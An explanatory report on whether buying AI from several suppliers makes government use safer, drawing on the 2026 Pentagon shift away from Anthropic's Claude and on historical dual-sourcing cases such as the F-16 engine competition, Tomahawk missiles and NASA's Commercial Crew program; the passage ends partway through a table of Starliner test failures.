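# Does Buying AI from Several Suppliers Make Government Use of It Safer?

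## What is multi-vendor procurement, and how could it affect safety?

Multi-vendor procurement means buying the same kind of product or service from two or more suppliers at once. Governments have done this for decades with missiles, jet engines and computer chips, usually to hold down prices or to guard against the loss of a factory. In 2026 it also became US policy for the most advanced artificial intelligence. Until then, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, had relied on a single model, Claude, for AI work on its classified networks. After a dispute with Claude's developer, Anthropic, over what the military could use the model for, the department announced agreements with eight other companies on May 1. In *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the department promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". Its chief technology officer,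 Emil Michael, said that day that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026).

President Trump extended the preference to the intelligence agencies on June 5. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave them and the Pentagon 120 days to change their buying procedures so they could quickly adopt advanced models "from multiple vendors". Whether this makes government use of AI safer depends a good deal on what "multiple vendors" means in practice.

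### Sourcing terms

Second sourcing means creating or keeping an additional supplier for something one supplier already provides. The buyer pays for a supplier it doesn't currently need. In single sourcing, several suppliers exist and the buyer chooses one. In sole sourcing, only one supplier can meet the need, perhaps because it holds the patents or nobody else has mastered the technology.

Federal purchasing language does not clearly separate the last two. An older edition of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchases, defines "sole source acquisition" more broadly. Its *Part 6--Competition Requirements* applies the term to any contract that an agency makes after negotiating with only one source, even if that source has rivals.

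In classified work, Claude was a single source from the Pentagon's perspective but a sole source from an analyst's. The Pentagon could choose among suppliers, having signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the summer of 2025. But only Anthropic's models were available for classified work, as DefenseScoop reported in *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), so an analyst at a classified terminal had no alternative.

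A split award divides one purchase between competing suppliers, often giving the larger share to the better offer. A buyer might give 60 percent of this year's order to the winner and 40 percent to the loser, then run the contest again next year. The smaller share keeps the loser in business, so the winner still has a competitor that could take the larger share next time.

Vendor lock-in means depending on a supplier in ways that make switching slow or expensive. It can happen even in a market with many suppliers, once an agency's data is stored in one company's format and its staff have learned that company's tools. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, has advised agencies since 2012 to preserve their ability to change cloud vendors. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), issued by the White House budget director, required civilian agencies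 to include protections against lock-in in their AI contracts, such as the right to move data and models elsewhere. The requirement does not cover national security systems, so it did not apply to the Pentagon's classified work.

### Where the policy came from

American second sourcing took shape in the semiconductor industry in the 1960s and 1970s, when the military required its chip suppliers to set up domestic second sources for electronically identical parts and give those firms the technical details they needed. This made it easier for new companies to enter the market and spread manufacturing knowledge faster. Congress then passed the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, which made full and open competition the standard for federal purchases, and defense officials of that decade turned to second sources largely to cut the price of weapons. The practice faded after the Cold War, as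 budgets shrank and officials remembered second suppliers that had cost a lot to set up and delivered products that did not work. The FAR's *Establishing or maintaining alternative sources* (2026) still lets an agency head exclude a supplier from a contract to create or keep another one, for any of six reasons. One is lower cost through competition. The rest concern having a supplier or a research capability available when the country needs it, for instance in a national emergency. None of the six concerns how carefully a supplier builds its product or how well the government can check it.

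Chips could have true second sources because the original maker handed over the design, but developers of proprietary AI models do not hand their models to competitors. A second AI supplier therefore usually provides a different model, with its own behavior and errors, and a buyer can't assume that one model can replace the other.

### Contracts, specialists and substitutes

Officials use "multi-vendor" for three arrangements that offer very different protection.

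Multi-vendor procurement can mean having several companies under contract. In 2025, the Pentagon had contracts with four AI developers, but only one was in classified use. The eight agreements of May 2026 began in a similar way. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies already had contracts while others were still finalizing details. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight had authorization, the official approval needed to run a system on a government network after a security review. Without authorization, soldiers and analysts can't use a company's system even if it has a contract. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, includes Michael's remarks that connecting software to classified systems takes a lot of work, so the department could not simply "turn on a few other models that easily".

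Another form of multi-vendor procurement is using different models for different tasks. By September 2026 the Pentagon was moving toward this on its classified systems. According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Michael said that military users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT better than Claude, found xAI's Grok much faster than both, and saw different attributes in each "depending on the mission". This specialization can improve the work, but it does little to help a unit that loses access to its chosen model. If one team has built its planning around ChatGPT and another has built its rapid searches around Grok, each still depends on one supplier.

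A ready substitute exists only when two models can do the same task, on the same network, at the time the buyer needs them. Both must be authorized, have access to the same data, and have been tested on the task, and users must know how to work with either. The Pentagon comes closest to this on GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified work. The portal opened with Google's Gemini, and ChatGPT and Grok joined on August 31, 2026, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). All three are approved for sensitive unclassified data. An officer drafting a logistics memo could probably switch from one to another within minutes. Being able to switch models in a system that helps select targets takes far more preparation, and the government must pay for it before anything has gone wrong.

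### The layers of an AI purchase

An agency that "buys Claude" or "buys ChatGPT" depends on several companies, with one company's product running on another's. One example is Maven Smart System, the platform the US military uses for intelligence and targeting. Claude reached classified networks through a 2024 deal with the data company Palantir and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business (Fortune, 2026).

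| Layer | What it does | In Maven, while it ran on Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and sets terms for its use | Anthropic |
| Cloud host | Runs the model on approved servers | Amazon Web Services |
| Integrator | Builds other companies' models into a system the government uses | Palantir |
| Gateway | Passes users' requests to one of several models | Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, with Claude as its language model |

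Official lists are longer. *M-24-18* (2024), a purchasing memo that the White House budget office (OMB) issued and has since withdrawn, also includes companies that collect and label data in the AI market. The definition of the "AI technology stack" in the June 2026 White House memorandum starts at a lower level, with chips and servers.

Several suppliers at one layer can depend on a single supplier at another. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, but OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to sell to defense agencies through Amazon's cloud for classified and unclassified work, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* (2026). Anthropic had used the same cloud. An agency that bought from both developers this way would depend on Amazon to host both models.

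Suppose, for illustration, that two interchangeable models are each out of service 1 percent of the time, at unrelated times. Both are out together only 0.01 percent of the time. If both run on one cloud host that is itself down 0.5 percent of the time, users lose both models about 0.51 percent of the time, roughly fifty times as much as without host outages. Adding a third or fourth model on the same host would barely change that figure. The host is a common cause, which is a shared flaw, dependency or attack that makes several systems fail together. Correlated failure is the broader term for failures of different systems that coincide more often than they would by chance.

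A customer can also depend on one developer through several hosts. Most customers previously needed Microsoft's cloud to use OpenAI's models, but since April 2026 customers have also been able to get them from Amazon's, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026). Arranging access through both clouds gives a customer some protection against an outage at either, but none against a flaw in the model.

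Integrators are harder to duplicate. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) points out that Palantir owns the Maven platform and licenses it to the military, although public money paid for its development. According to CSIS, the platform had roughly 80,000 users. Palantir says its software can work with any model. If so, the Pentagon can change developers more easily, but each new model it connects through the platform gives it another reason to stay with Palantir. GenAI.mil has a milder form of the same weakness, because a portal failure would cut users off from all three of its models.

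The eight companies that signed with the Pentagon in May 2026 also supply different layers of AI systems, so the Pentagon did not gain eight replacements for Claude. OpenAI, Google, the startup Reflection and SpaceX are primarily model developers in this arrangement. SpaceX had absorbed xAI by then, as the Office of Senator Warren noted in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies. Oracle is best known for databases and cloud services, and NVIDIA for chips. NVIDIA has also backed Reflection.

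### Four ways the number of suppliers can matter

Resilience is the most familiar of them. A supplier may suffer an outage, go bankrupt or leave, as Google left the Maven program in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. Its model may also fall behind, a danger Michael stressed in September when he said that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. Resilience also requires accurate output. A model that stays online but gives wrong answers can do more damage than one that shuts down, because people keep acting on those answers. A second model helps catch errors only if someone compares the answers and the two models do not make the same error. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that comparing models side by side also teaches users how much these systems differ, which she saw as part of the training users need to avoid relying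 too heavily on machines.

Having several suppliers also gives a government more bargaining power. It can demand more safety testing, but it can also demand that a developer drop its safety limits, and go to a rival if the developer refuses. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, sees in the June memorandum an effort to gain leverage over companies whose technology the government cannot build itself. In Nguyen's reading, rivals would be brought in quickly so that no company becomes a choke point. The procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman is warier, and warns in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that companies afraid to negotiate will not push back when the government's own terms are inadequate.

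The effect on security is harder to judge. Every supplier brings its own employees, software updates and network connections, any of which could give a thief or a spy a way in. But an attacker who finds a weakness in one model may not be able to use it against another. The models need protection too, and the White House memorandum calls for partnerships with AI companies against "distillation attacks", in which an adversary copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

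Finally, the government has to test these systems and monitor them in use. Toh and Mullins argue that the military has limited capacity to do so even now, because it mostly rents access to technology that others control. For civilian agencies, Vought called for contract terms that allow regular evaluation, for example quarterly or twice a year, using test data that the vendor cannot see. An agency with four developers has to repeat that work for each of them, and again whenever one releases a new version, though it can also compare the models with each other. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the bill would direct the defense secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

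### A disputed word

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was partly over what counts as safe. Anthropic insisted on two usage restrictions, which are limits a developer sets, by contract or by technical means, on what its model may be used for. The restrictions were against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted "any lawful use", a contract standard that lets the government use a model for anything the law permits. When Anthropic refused, the department designated it a supply chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from certain contracts. A federal district judge ruled against the designation in August 2026.

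People who worry that the law lags behind the technology see such a restriction as a safeguard because it blocks harmful uses that no statute yet forbids. Military officials see it as an operational hazard, since a tool that refuses a request during a mission could lead to deaths. The White House memorandum reflects the officials' view. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which personnel depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

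Contract wording may not settle the matter either. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but it says it kept full discretion over the filters that monitor and can block requests. Tillipman, in Washington Technology, finds nothing in the published parts of the contract to establish which provision would take precedence if the filters blocked a lawful use. Nguyen raises the larger question of whether the developer, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should decide which uses are allowed. The answer affects how to judge a purchase. If a department replaces a developer that forbids autonomous weapons with two that allow them, it is better protected against an interruption but loses a private check on its actions.

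## Did a second supplier make weapons safer?

Jet engines are the best-documented case of a government bringing in a second supplier because the first one's product was failing. In the late 1970s, the US Air Force's two newest fighters, the twin-engine F-15 and the single-engine F-16, used the same engine model, Pratt & Whitney's F100. Pilots had so much trouble with it that the Air Force paid General Electric (GE) to develop a rival. In 1984 it began dividing its orders between the two companies, whose contest is still known in the industry as the Great Engine War.

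### Trouble with the F100

The F100 engine entered service in 1974 with about twice the thrust-to-weight ratio of the best earlier fighter engines. The Air Force had asked for this, according to Camm's *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* (1993), a case study for the research institute RAND. But the engine had two serious faults.

One problem was stall-stagnation, in which the airflow through the compressor is disturbed and does not recover, so the pilot has to shut the engine down and restart it in flight. *The Air Force and the Great Engine War* (Drewes, 1987) reports that F-15 pilots had experienced 223 stagnations by July 1977. They had a second engine to rely on, but the F-16 has only one, so its pilot could only try to restart it, attempt an emergency landing or eject.

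The F100 also wore out quickly. Each time a pilot pushes the throttle to full power and pulls it back, the turbine heats and cools, and the repeated expansion and contraction weakens the metal. The Air Force's design requirement allowed for 1,765 of these cycles over the engine's life. Its pilots were on course to make 10,360, because the new aircraft let them maneuver in ways no earlier fighter had. Turbine blades cracked and broke off, sometimes flying out through the side of the engine.

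The Air Force wanted Pratt to fix all this. Pratt replied that the engine met its specification and that further work would cost extra. Pratt had a fair case. Even Drewes, an Air Force colonel who wanted to tell a story the service could be proud of, concludes that it "asked for a race horse, and Pratt produced one." The F100 had passed the required 150-hour endurance test, which the Air Force itself had modified, and the contract set no durability standard for throttle cycles. Four months after hiring Pratt, the same Air Force division did include a durability requirement in a contract with GE for a bomber engine. Camm reports that Pratt's engineers had warned early on that the F100 would be expensive to maintain, and that officials told them to worry about that later.

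In September 1975 the Air Force had also given up its best legal tool, a clause obliging Pratt to correct deficiencies, as part of a settlement in which Pratt agreed to fix a specified list of faults. After that, Air Force officials who took technical problems to Pratt felt they were dealing with lawyers instead of engineers. They once arranged to meet some of Pratt's best engineers at an Atlanta airport hotel without telling the company's top management.

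In the meantime the Air Force worked around the faults. It warned pilots against sudden throttle movements at high altitude and low speed, where stagnation was most likely, and mechanics turned down the engines' thrust for peacetime flying. The Air Force planned to turn the thrust back up in a war and accept the risk of stagnation.

### Paying for a rival

GE had lost the competitions to power the F-15 and F-16, and in 1977 President Carter canceled production of the B-1 bomber, whose engine GE was developing. The company had already used its own money to build a demonstration fighter engine based on the bomber engine's core, and needed a customer for it.

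Congress had given the Navy $41 million to develop a new engine for the F-14 fighter, and the Navy had not spent it. Air Force staff arranged to take over $33 million of this. In March 1979 the Air Force hired GE to put its engine in an F-16 and fly it within 30 months. GE got about 90 percent of the program's development money and Pratt about 10 percent, which Pratt's allies in Congress called unfair. The Air Force answered that Pratt was already receiving large sums to improve the F100. Drewes writes that nobody at that stage seriously expected to buy GE's engine in quantity. The Air Force wanted to have a tested alternative available, and hoped that this would make Pratt more cooperative.

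A month later, workers went on strike at two of Pratt's subcontractors, one making forgings and the other bearings. The strikes lasted five months, and at the worst point in 1980 the Air Force was short 90 to 100 engines. Although Pratt had not caused the strikes, they persuaded reluctant generals to pay for an alternative. President Reagan's revival of the B-1 in 1981 then made the alternative cheaper, because GE could spread its factory costs over bomber and fighter engines that shared many parts.

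In December 1982, while the Air Force was preparing a formal competition, Pratt made an unsolicited offer of almost 2,300 engines at a fixed price, with warranties it had refused to give in 1977 and 1978. The Air Force turned the offer down and asked both companies to bid on about 2,000 engines over six years. It wanted protection against defects for three years or 1,000 flight hours, and coverage of the combustor and high-pressure turbine for eight years or 3,000 throttle cycles. Each bidder also had to guarantee a limit on how often mechanics would need to remove an engine from an aircraft.

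GE offered to charge less for its warranty if it won a smaller share of the order. Pratt made a good offer for the whole order, but for any smaller share it priced its warranty at about three times what the Air Force expected the covered repairs to cost. On February 3, 1984, the Air Force split the first year's order anyway, buying 120 engines from GE for F-16s and 40 from Pratt for F-15s. GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984) found that the split cost more than giving the whole order to either company. The Air Force defended the extra cost by citing savings in later competitions, more responsive contractors, a larger production base and protection against interruptions, and GAO judged the decision reasonable.

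Both new engines were expected to be far better than the old one. The comparisons Camm gives date from 1986, the year the new engines reached operational squadrons, so they rest largely on testing and projections.

| Measure | Earlier F100 | GE's F110-GE-100 | Pratt's F100-PW-220 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall-stagnations per 1,000 flight hours | 0.2–1.0 | 0 | 0–0.05 |
| Life of the hot section, in throttle cycles | 1,800 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
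| Engine removals per 1,000 flight hours | 7.3 | 3.0–4.0 | 3.6–4.4 |
| Maintenance hours per flight hour | 8.5 | 3.3–4.3 | 4.0–4.6 |
| Cost per flight hour | $585 | $215–315 | $285–345 |

Pratt also charged less per engine than it had previously offered, and after losing most of the first order it cut its warranty prices significantly. The two companies continued to compete every year. The Los Angeles Times' *GE Beaten for Biggest Share of Jet Engine Business* reports that Pratt won the larger share for fiscal 1990, 138 engines to GE's 93.

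### The accident record

The Air Force Safety Center tracks how often engine trouble leads to a Class A mishap, the most serious class, which includes any accident that kills someone or destroys an aircraft. Its F-16 figures run to June 30, 2021.

| Engine | Maker and generation | Engine-related Class A mishaps | Rate per 100,000 engine flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| F100-PW-200 | Pratt, before the competition | 50 | 1.84 |
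| F110-GE-100 | GE, 1984 competition | 42 | 0.99 |
| F100-PW-220 | Pratt, 1984 competition | 24 | 0.96 |
| F110-GE-129 | GE, more powerful successor | 11 | 0.76 |
| F100-PW-229 | Pratt, more powerful successor | 0 | 0 (in 466,806 hours) |

The two engines that competed in 1984 had roughly half as many serious mishaps per hour flown as the original F-16 engine. At the original engine's rate, they would have had about 124 instead of 66. With this many mishaps, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

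The engine from GE, the new supplier, has almost the same safety record as Pratt's improved engine, so an F-16 pilot was no safer with GE's. If competition saved aircraft, it did so largely by pushing Pratt to build a better engine.

Pratt's latest engine had no mishaps in 466,806 hours, but a true rate as high as 0.64 per 100,000 hours would still be consistent with that record. If mishaps occur at random at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is e<sup>−rate × hours</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when the rate multiplied by the hours is about three. Three divided by 466,806 hours is 0.64 per 100,000. That is not far below the 0.76 recorded for GE's engine of the same generation, which is based on only 11 mishaps.

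Engines remained a danger long after the split. They were the main cause of the F-16's serious accidents in 2001, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Viper Crash Rate is Up, Again*.

### How much was due to competition?

The F100 was improving before GE had a contract. F-15 pilots reported 9 stalls per 1,000 engine flying hours in early 1976 and 4.1 by the end of 1977, after Pratt changed the afterburner controls. For the F-16, Pratt added a part that kept pressure disturbances from reaching the engine core. *Goodbye Stagnation* (1979), an article published in an aerospace journal that November, more than four years before the split award, treated the problem as an early one that the engine had outgrown. That was premature, and the same year William Perry, then the Pentagon's research chief, called the F100's failure rate "unacceptable".

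Better inspection also helped, and it didn't require a rival supplier. In March 1979 the Air Force began examining turbines with a flexible fiber-optic scope while the engine was still in the aircraft. By late November mechanics had found and replaced damaged blades and vanes in 174 engine cores, and turbine failures had fallen sharply.

The two engines in the 1984 competition also carried fairly low technical risk. Both were derivatives, in which the maker changes selected parts of an existing engine instead of starting again. GE adapted a bomber engine with a durable core, and Pratt replaced the parts of the F100 that had caused trouble. The Air Force knew much more about engine wear than it had in 1970. It had new durability tests based on how pilots flew, and since 1977 it had had a permanent propulsion office whose staff applied lessons from one engine to the next. Camm lists competition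 as one of four reasons the programs went well, along with the low technical risk, the experienced managers and the way the contracts were written. People who worked on the engines told him they would have produced the same designs without the warranties.

The accident figures don't show how much each of these causes contributed. The Air Force had no comparable group of F-16s with engines that Pratt had improved without a competitor. The original engine also flew many of its hours when the F-16 was new and crews were still learning to operate it, and a troubled engine has more room to improve than a good one.

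Pratt's behavior is better evidence that competition helped. The Air Force wanted a digital engine control to make the F100 safer and easier to operate, and thought Pratt had agreed to share the cost. Drewes writes that after the Air Force struggled to get its $40 million share from Congress, Pratt said the project would really cost $100 million, and the improvement did not go ahead. The same kind of control later became a central feature of the engine Pratt entered against GE. Government money paid for much of its development, so competition did not replace funding. But the Air Force had been funding F100 improvements for years, and Pratt became much more forthcoming once it could lose the business.

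Competition therefore probably brought some of the safety gains sooner, and may have led to a few that Pratt would otherwise have resisted. Nobody knows how much of the fall in accidents was due to competition.

### The F-35's canceled second engine

The government made the opposite choice with the F-35, a stealth fighter expected to make up as much as 95 percent of America's manned fighter fleet by 2035. Its original engine was Pratt's F135. Congress worried about a monopoly and in 1996 ordered work on an alternative, which GE developed with Rolls-Royce as the F136. The two engines were to have different designs but fit the same aircraft.

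The Pentagon awarded GE a $2.4 billion development contract in 2005 and decided four months later that it no longer wanted the engine. Congress kept funding it and ordered three independent reviews. *Thinking About an "Engine War"* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009) reports their estimates of how much competition would have to save to pay for itself. The Government Accountability Office estimated about 12 percent, the Pentagon's cost analysts estimated 25 percent, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the government, estimated 40 percent if savings came only from buying the engines. The last two doubted that the program would save money unless the companies also competed for decades of maintenance work. An Air Force general estimated the program's cost at $4.3 billion through 2015.

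Supporters said that a second engine would make both contractors more responsive and improve reliability. They also saw it as insurance, because with only one type of engine, a single flaw could ground nearly the entire fighter force. The Air Force had never faced that risk when it flew many types of aircraft. Opponents replied that fleetwide engine failures were extremely rare and that most fighters had only one type of engine. They added that two designs would need two sets of spare parts and double the number of engine problems to solve.

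That last objection is serious for safety because mechanics have to learn two engines, and each design builds up flying hours more slowly, so its hidden faults may take longer to appear. But if one design has a fault, the other half of the fleet can still fly.

Congress wrote a preference for second suppliers into law in the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009, which named dual-sourcing as a way to ensure competition. CSBA's *The Effects of Competition on Defense Acquisitions* notes this provision and warns that competition is no cure-all. But in 2011 Congress agreed to end the F136 engine program. Some applauded the decision, though many officials feared that near-term budget pressure had outweighed the long-term benefits, according to *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was*, an article in the Defense Acquisition Research Journal.

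Some of the problems that supporters of a second engine had predicted did occur. The Pentagon grounded every F-35 in February 2013 after inspectors found a cracked turbine blade, and again in July 2014 after an engine caught fire during a takeoff in Florida. In 2021 dozens of F-35s could not fly because repair depots were not returning engines fast enough. A second engine might have kept part of the fleet flying each time, but it would also have had early faults of its own, and the depots would have had two types of engine to repair. By 2023 the debate had started again, and one advocate told AIN (2023) that the F-35 needed a newly developed engine as its second.

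### What missiles add

Researchers can compare more missile programs than engine programs, but most of the research is about cost. The research is still relevant to safety, because money spent on a second factory cannot be spent on testing or spare parts.

The economist Thomas Lyon found in *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?* (2006) that the Pentagon added a second missile supplier more often after the original supplier had shown quality control problems. Failure to bring down costs did not explain the choice. In *Back to the Future*, Letts, McGinn and Beutel write that second sourcing still tends to be a reaction to something that has gone wrong.

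This habit can mislead anyone who simply compares programs with one supplier to programs with two. If buyers add suppliers mainly to troubled missiles, the two-supplier group will look expensive even when the second supplier helped, because those missiles would have cost more anyway. Lyon corrected for this and found that a second source reduced costs significantly. Comparing a single weapon before and after it gets a second supplier, as with the F100, has the opposite bias and makes the supplier look more helpful than it was. The buyer adds the supplier when the problems are at their worst, and some improvement would probably have followed anyway.

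Other researchers reached less favorable conclusions. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990), from Virginia Tech, found that dual sourcing lost the government money in all four missile programs it examined. Much of the difference in the contractors' prices came from production rates, since a factory that makes fewer missiles a year usually makes each one less efficiently.

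The Tomahawk cruise missile shows how uncertain these estimates are. General Dynamics had built the airframe and McDonnell Douglas the guidance system. In 1982 the Pentagon authorized a plan for them to exchange technology so that each could build the whole missile. They would compete every year for the larger share, with each firm guaranteed at least 30 percent. Birkler and Large's *Dual-Source Procurement in the Tomahawk Program*, another RAND study, gives estimates of total savings ranging from $433 million to $1.5 billion. One estimate put the second source's break-even point at 130 missiles, and two others put it at 1,400.

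Nobody can observe what a single supplier would have charged, so analysts project it from early prices. They use a learning curve, which assumes that the cost of a missile falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

unit cost = cost of first unit × n<sup>log₂(slope)</sup>

Here n is the missile's place in the production sequence. The Tomahawk office used a slope of 87.1 percent, meaning that each doubling of production cut the unit cost to 87.1 percent of its previous level. It calculated this slope from the first two batches, reasoning that upcoming competition might already have lowered the prices of the next two. Using all four batches would have given a slope of 86.1 percent and reduced the estimated savings by about $500 million.

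Competition clearly had some effect on Tomahawk prices. In 1987 McDonnell Douglas won 60 percent of the order by bidding about 15 percent less than General Dynamics, which cut its own price sharply the next year. But conditions for competition were unusually good. Setting up the second producer cost less than 2 percent of the projected production bill, and the order was large enough to keep two factories busy.

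Tomahawk also offers a little evidence about quality. The government had wanted one company to guarantee the whole missile, but General Dynamics refused to cover a guidance system built by another company. Once each company made both parts, each agreed to guarantee its complete missile. This gave the companies a reason to find production faults, but both built the same design, so a design flaw would have affected missiles from either factory. The F-16's two engine types offered more protection because GE and Pratt had designed them separately.

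Washington (1997), in *A Review of the Literature*, compared different studies' findings on the same weapons. For one version of the Sidewinder missile, the results ranged from a 1 percent saving to a 71 percent loss. The studies used different data and defined savings differently, and many of the early ones left out the cost of running the competition or equipping the second factory. Washington concluded that competition probably did save money overall, but far less than the 25 percent that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had claimed. One study in the review found that losses were likely when factories were running above 80 percent of capacity. Another found no significant difference in quality between items from sole-source and competitive producers, but it covered only spare parts.

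Savings also depend on the type of missile. *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement*, an earlier paper by the same economist (Lyon, 2000), used data on 14 missile systems and found no apparent savings from dual sourcing for simple missiles. For the average complex missile, a second supplier lowered unit costs by the seventh year. This delay helps explain the disagreement, since a study of a short production run will count the setup cost and miss most of the benefit.

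The research therefore gives only modest support to the idea that competition pays for itself, and almost none to the idea that it reliably improves quality. It does suggest that governments turn to second suppliers when they are worried about quality, as the Air Force did with the F100.

### Why the Air Force had leverage

Pratt had a large airline business, and its president once told a reporter that losing the F100 wouldn't matter if the company's new commercial engines succeeded. But the US Air Force dominated demand for engines like the F100. Airlines had no use for a fighter engine with an afterburner, and most foreign air forces wanted what the US Air Force flew. Within months of the split, Israel and Turkey had both chosen GE's engine for F-16s. The large AI developers sell mainly to businesses and the public, so they can more easily afford to lose a military contract.

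It also mattered that both sides could measure the problem by counting stagnations per 1,000 flight hours, throttle cycles before an overhaul and engines removed for repair. The Air Force could write these numbers into a warranty and check them against its own maintenance records. Earlier, it had been paying Pratt to improve an engine that already met the contract on paper.

The F100 itself came out of a competition. Pratt had beaten GE for the F-15 contract in 1970, when the Air Force cared most about thrust and weight, and it delivered an engine with superb thrust for its weight and a short life. In 1983 the two companies competed on durability, ease of repair and the cost of ownership, and both produced engines that lasted. The results of competition depended on what the Air Force asked for. Buyers of spacecraft and AI models can likewise use competition to demand more caution or less.

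Finally, the Air Force's threat to buy elsewhere was believable. GE had flown its engine in an F-16 by 1981 and would soon have a production line for the B-1. The Air Force spent about $330 million developing the new GE engine, rather than the $1.5 billion it would have expected to spend on one designed from scratch. Pratt made its generous December 1982 offer before GE had won any of the production order, so Pratt was already responding to the prospect of a rival.

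A threat to switch suppliers lasts only if someone keeps the alternative ready. In 2020 the Air Force decided to buy the F-15EX, a new version of the F-15, with GE engines only. Pratt, which had fought competition on the F-15, F-16 and F-35, protested that it should be allowed to compete, according to Aviation Week's *Possible New 'Engine War' Recasts Pratt As Champion Of Competition*. Pratt engines had powered F-15s since 1974, but the Air Force warned that opening the new aircraft to competition would delay it by two to three years.

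## Can the wish to keep a second supplier lower safety standards?

A buyer that has spent years and billions of dollars on an alternative may find it hard to admit that the alternative isn't good enough. NASA ran into this problem with its Commercial Crew Program, which buys astronaut flights to the International Space Station from two companies. The Air Force's two engine makers had both delivered working engines, but only one of NASA's suppliers, SpaceX, has carried crews regularly since 2020. Boeing has carried one crew, in 2024, and NASA judged its spacecraft too risky to bring them home.

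### Why NASA wanted two spacecraft

After the space shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had to buy seats on Russia's Soyuz for as much as $90 million each, according to the NASA inspector general's overview, *Unlocking the Future Space Economy Through NASA’s Commercial Crew and Cargo Transportation*. In 2014 NASA signed fixed-price contracts for two American replacements. Boeing got $4.2 billion for its Starliner capsule and SpaceX $2.6 billion for Crew Dragon. NASA wanted one capsule to be available if the other was late or grounded, as SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) explains. It also wanted the two designs to differ, as the F-16's engines had.

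In 2020, NASA gave Crew Dragon its human-rating certification, which allows it to carry astronauts routinely. By June 2026, Crew Dragon had flown 12 crewed missions for the Commercial Crew Program, while Starliner was six years behind schedule and still uncertified. These figures come from NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, which summarizes an audit published that month.

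In June 2024, astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew the first crewed test of Starliner, the second supplier's capsule. As they approached the station, five of the small thrusters that steer the capsule stopped working. According to Emily B (2026), in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, engineers eventually concluded that heat had turned some of the oxidizer to vapor on its way to the thrusters, and that seals in the valves had swelled and blocked part of the flow. Pressure in the combustion chambers then went outside the limits in the control software, which stopped using those thrusters. Starliner could no longer move forward toward the station. Controllers and crew got four of the five thrusters working again, and the capsule docked.

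After weeks of tests, NASA sent Starliner home empty that September. Wilmore and Williams, who had expected to be gone eight to 14 days, returned in a Crew Dragon in March 2025. Starliner landed safely, but another thruster failed on the way down. If its one remaining backup had failed too, a crew on board would have died, according to the investigation quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them*.

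Without Crew Dragon, NASA would have had to choose between using a capsule it didn't trust and asking Russia for seats, and a new Soyuz took three years to build. NASA could not have known in 2014 which of its two suppliers would rescue the other's passengers. The June 2026 audit found that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because of its long experience in space. If NASA had picked a single supplier on that basis, it might well have picked the one that failed.

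Flights to the station could still fail from a common cause, though. As of 2026, Crew Dragon, SpaceX's cargo capsule and Northrop Grumman's Cygnus cargo ship all launched on SpaceX's Falcon 9.

### Decisions in Boeing's favor

In 2016 NASA agreed to pay Boeing $287.2 million more than the fixed prices in its contract for four future missions. NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019) reports that NASA did this to avoid an expected 18-month gap in flights and to keep Boeing as the second supplier. NASA gave SpaceX no chance to propose its own solution, although SpaceX had previously offered to deliver faster than Boeing. The inspector general called $187 million of the extra money unnecessary, but NASA rejected the finding that it had overpaid. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Worries About Commercial Crew Schedule, Says NASA "Overpaid"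 Boeing*, senior program officials had believed that Boeing could not afford to continue without the higher prices.

That decision cost money, but it did not lower a safety standard. The later decisions concerned a spacecraft with a poor test record.

| Date | Event | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | First uncrewed test | A clock error led the capsule to fire its thrusters excessively, miss its planned orbit and lose ten thrusters |
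| August 2021 | Launch attempt for the second uncrewed test | 13 of 24 oxidizer valves stuck closed |
| May 2022 | Second uncrewed test | The capsule reached the station, but three thrusters failed |
| June 2024 | First crewed test | Five thrusters failed near the station, and seven of eight helium manifolds leaked |
| September 2024 | Return without the crew | A thruster in the crew module failed during descent |

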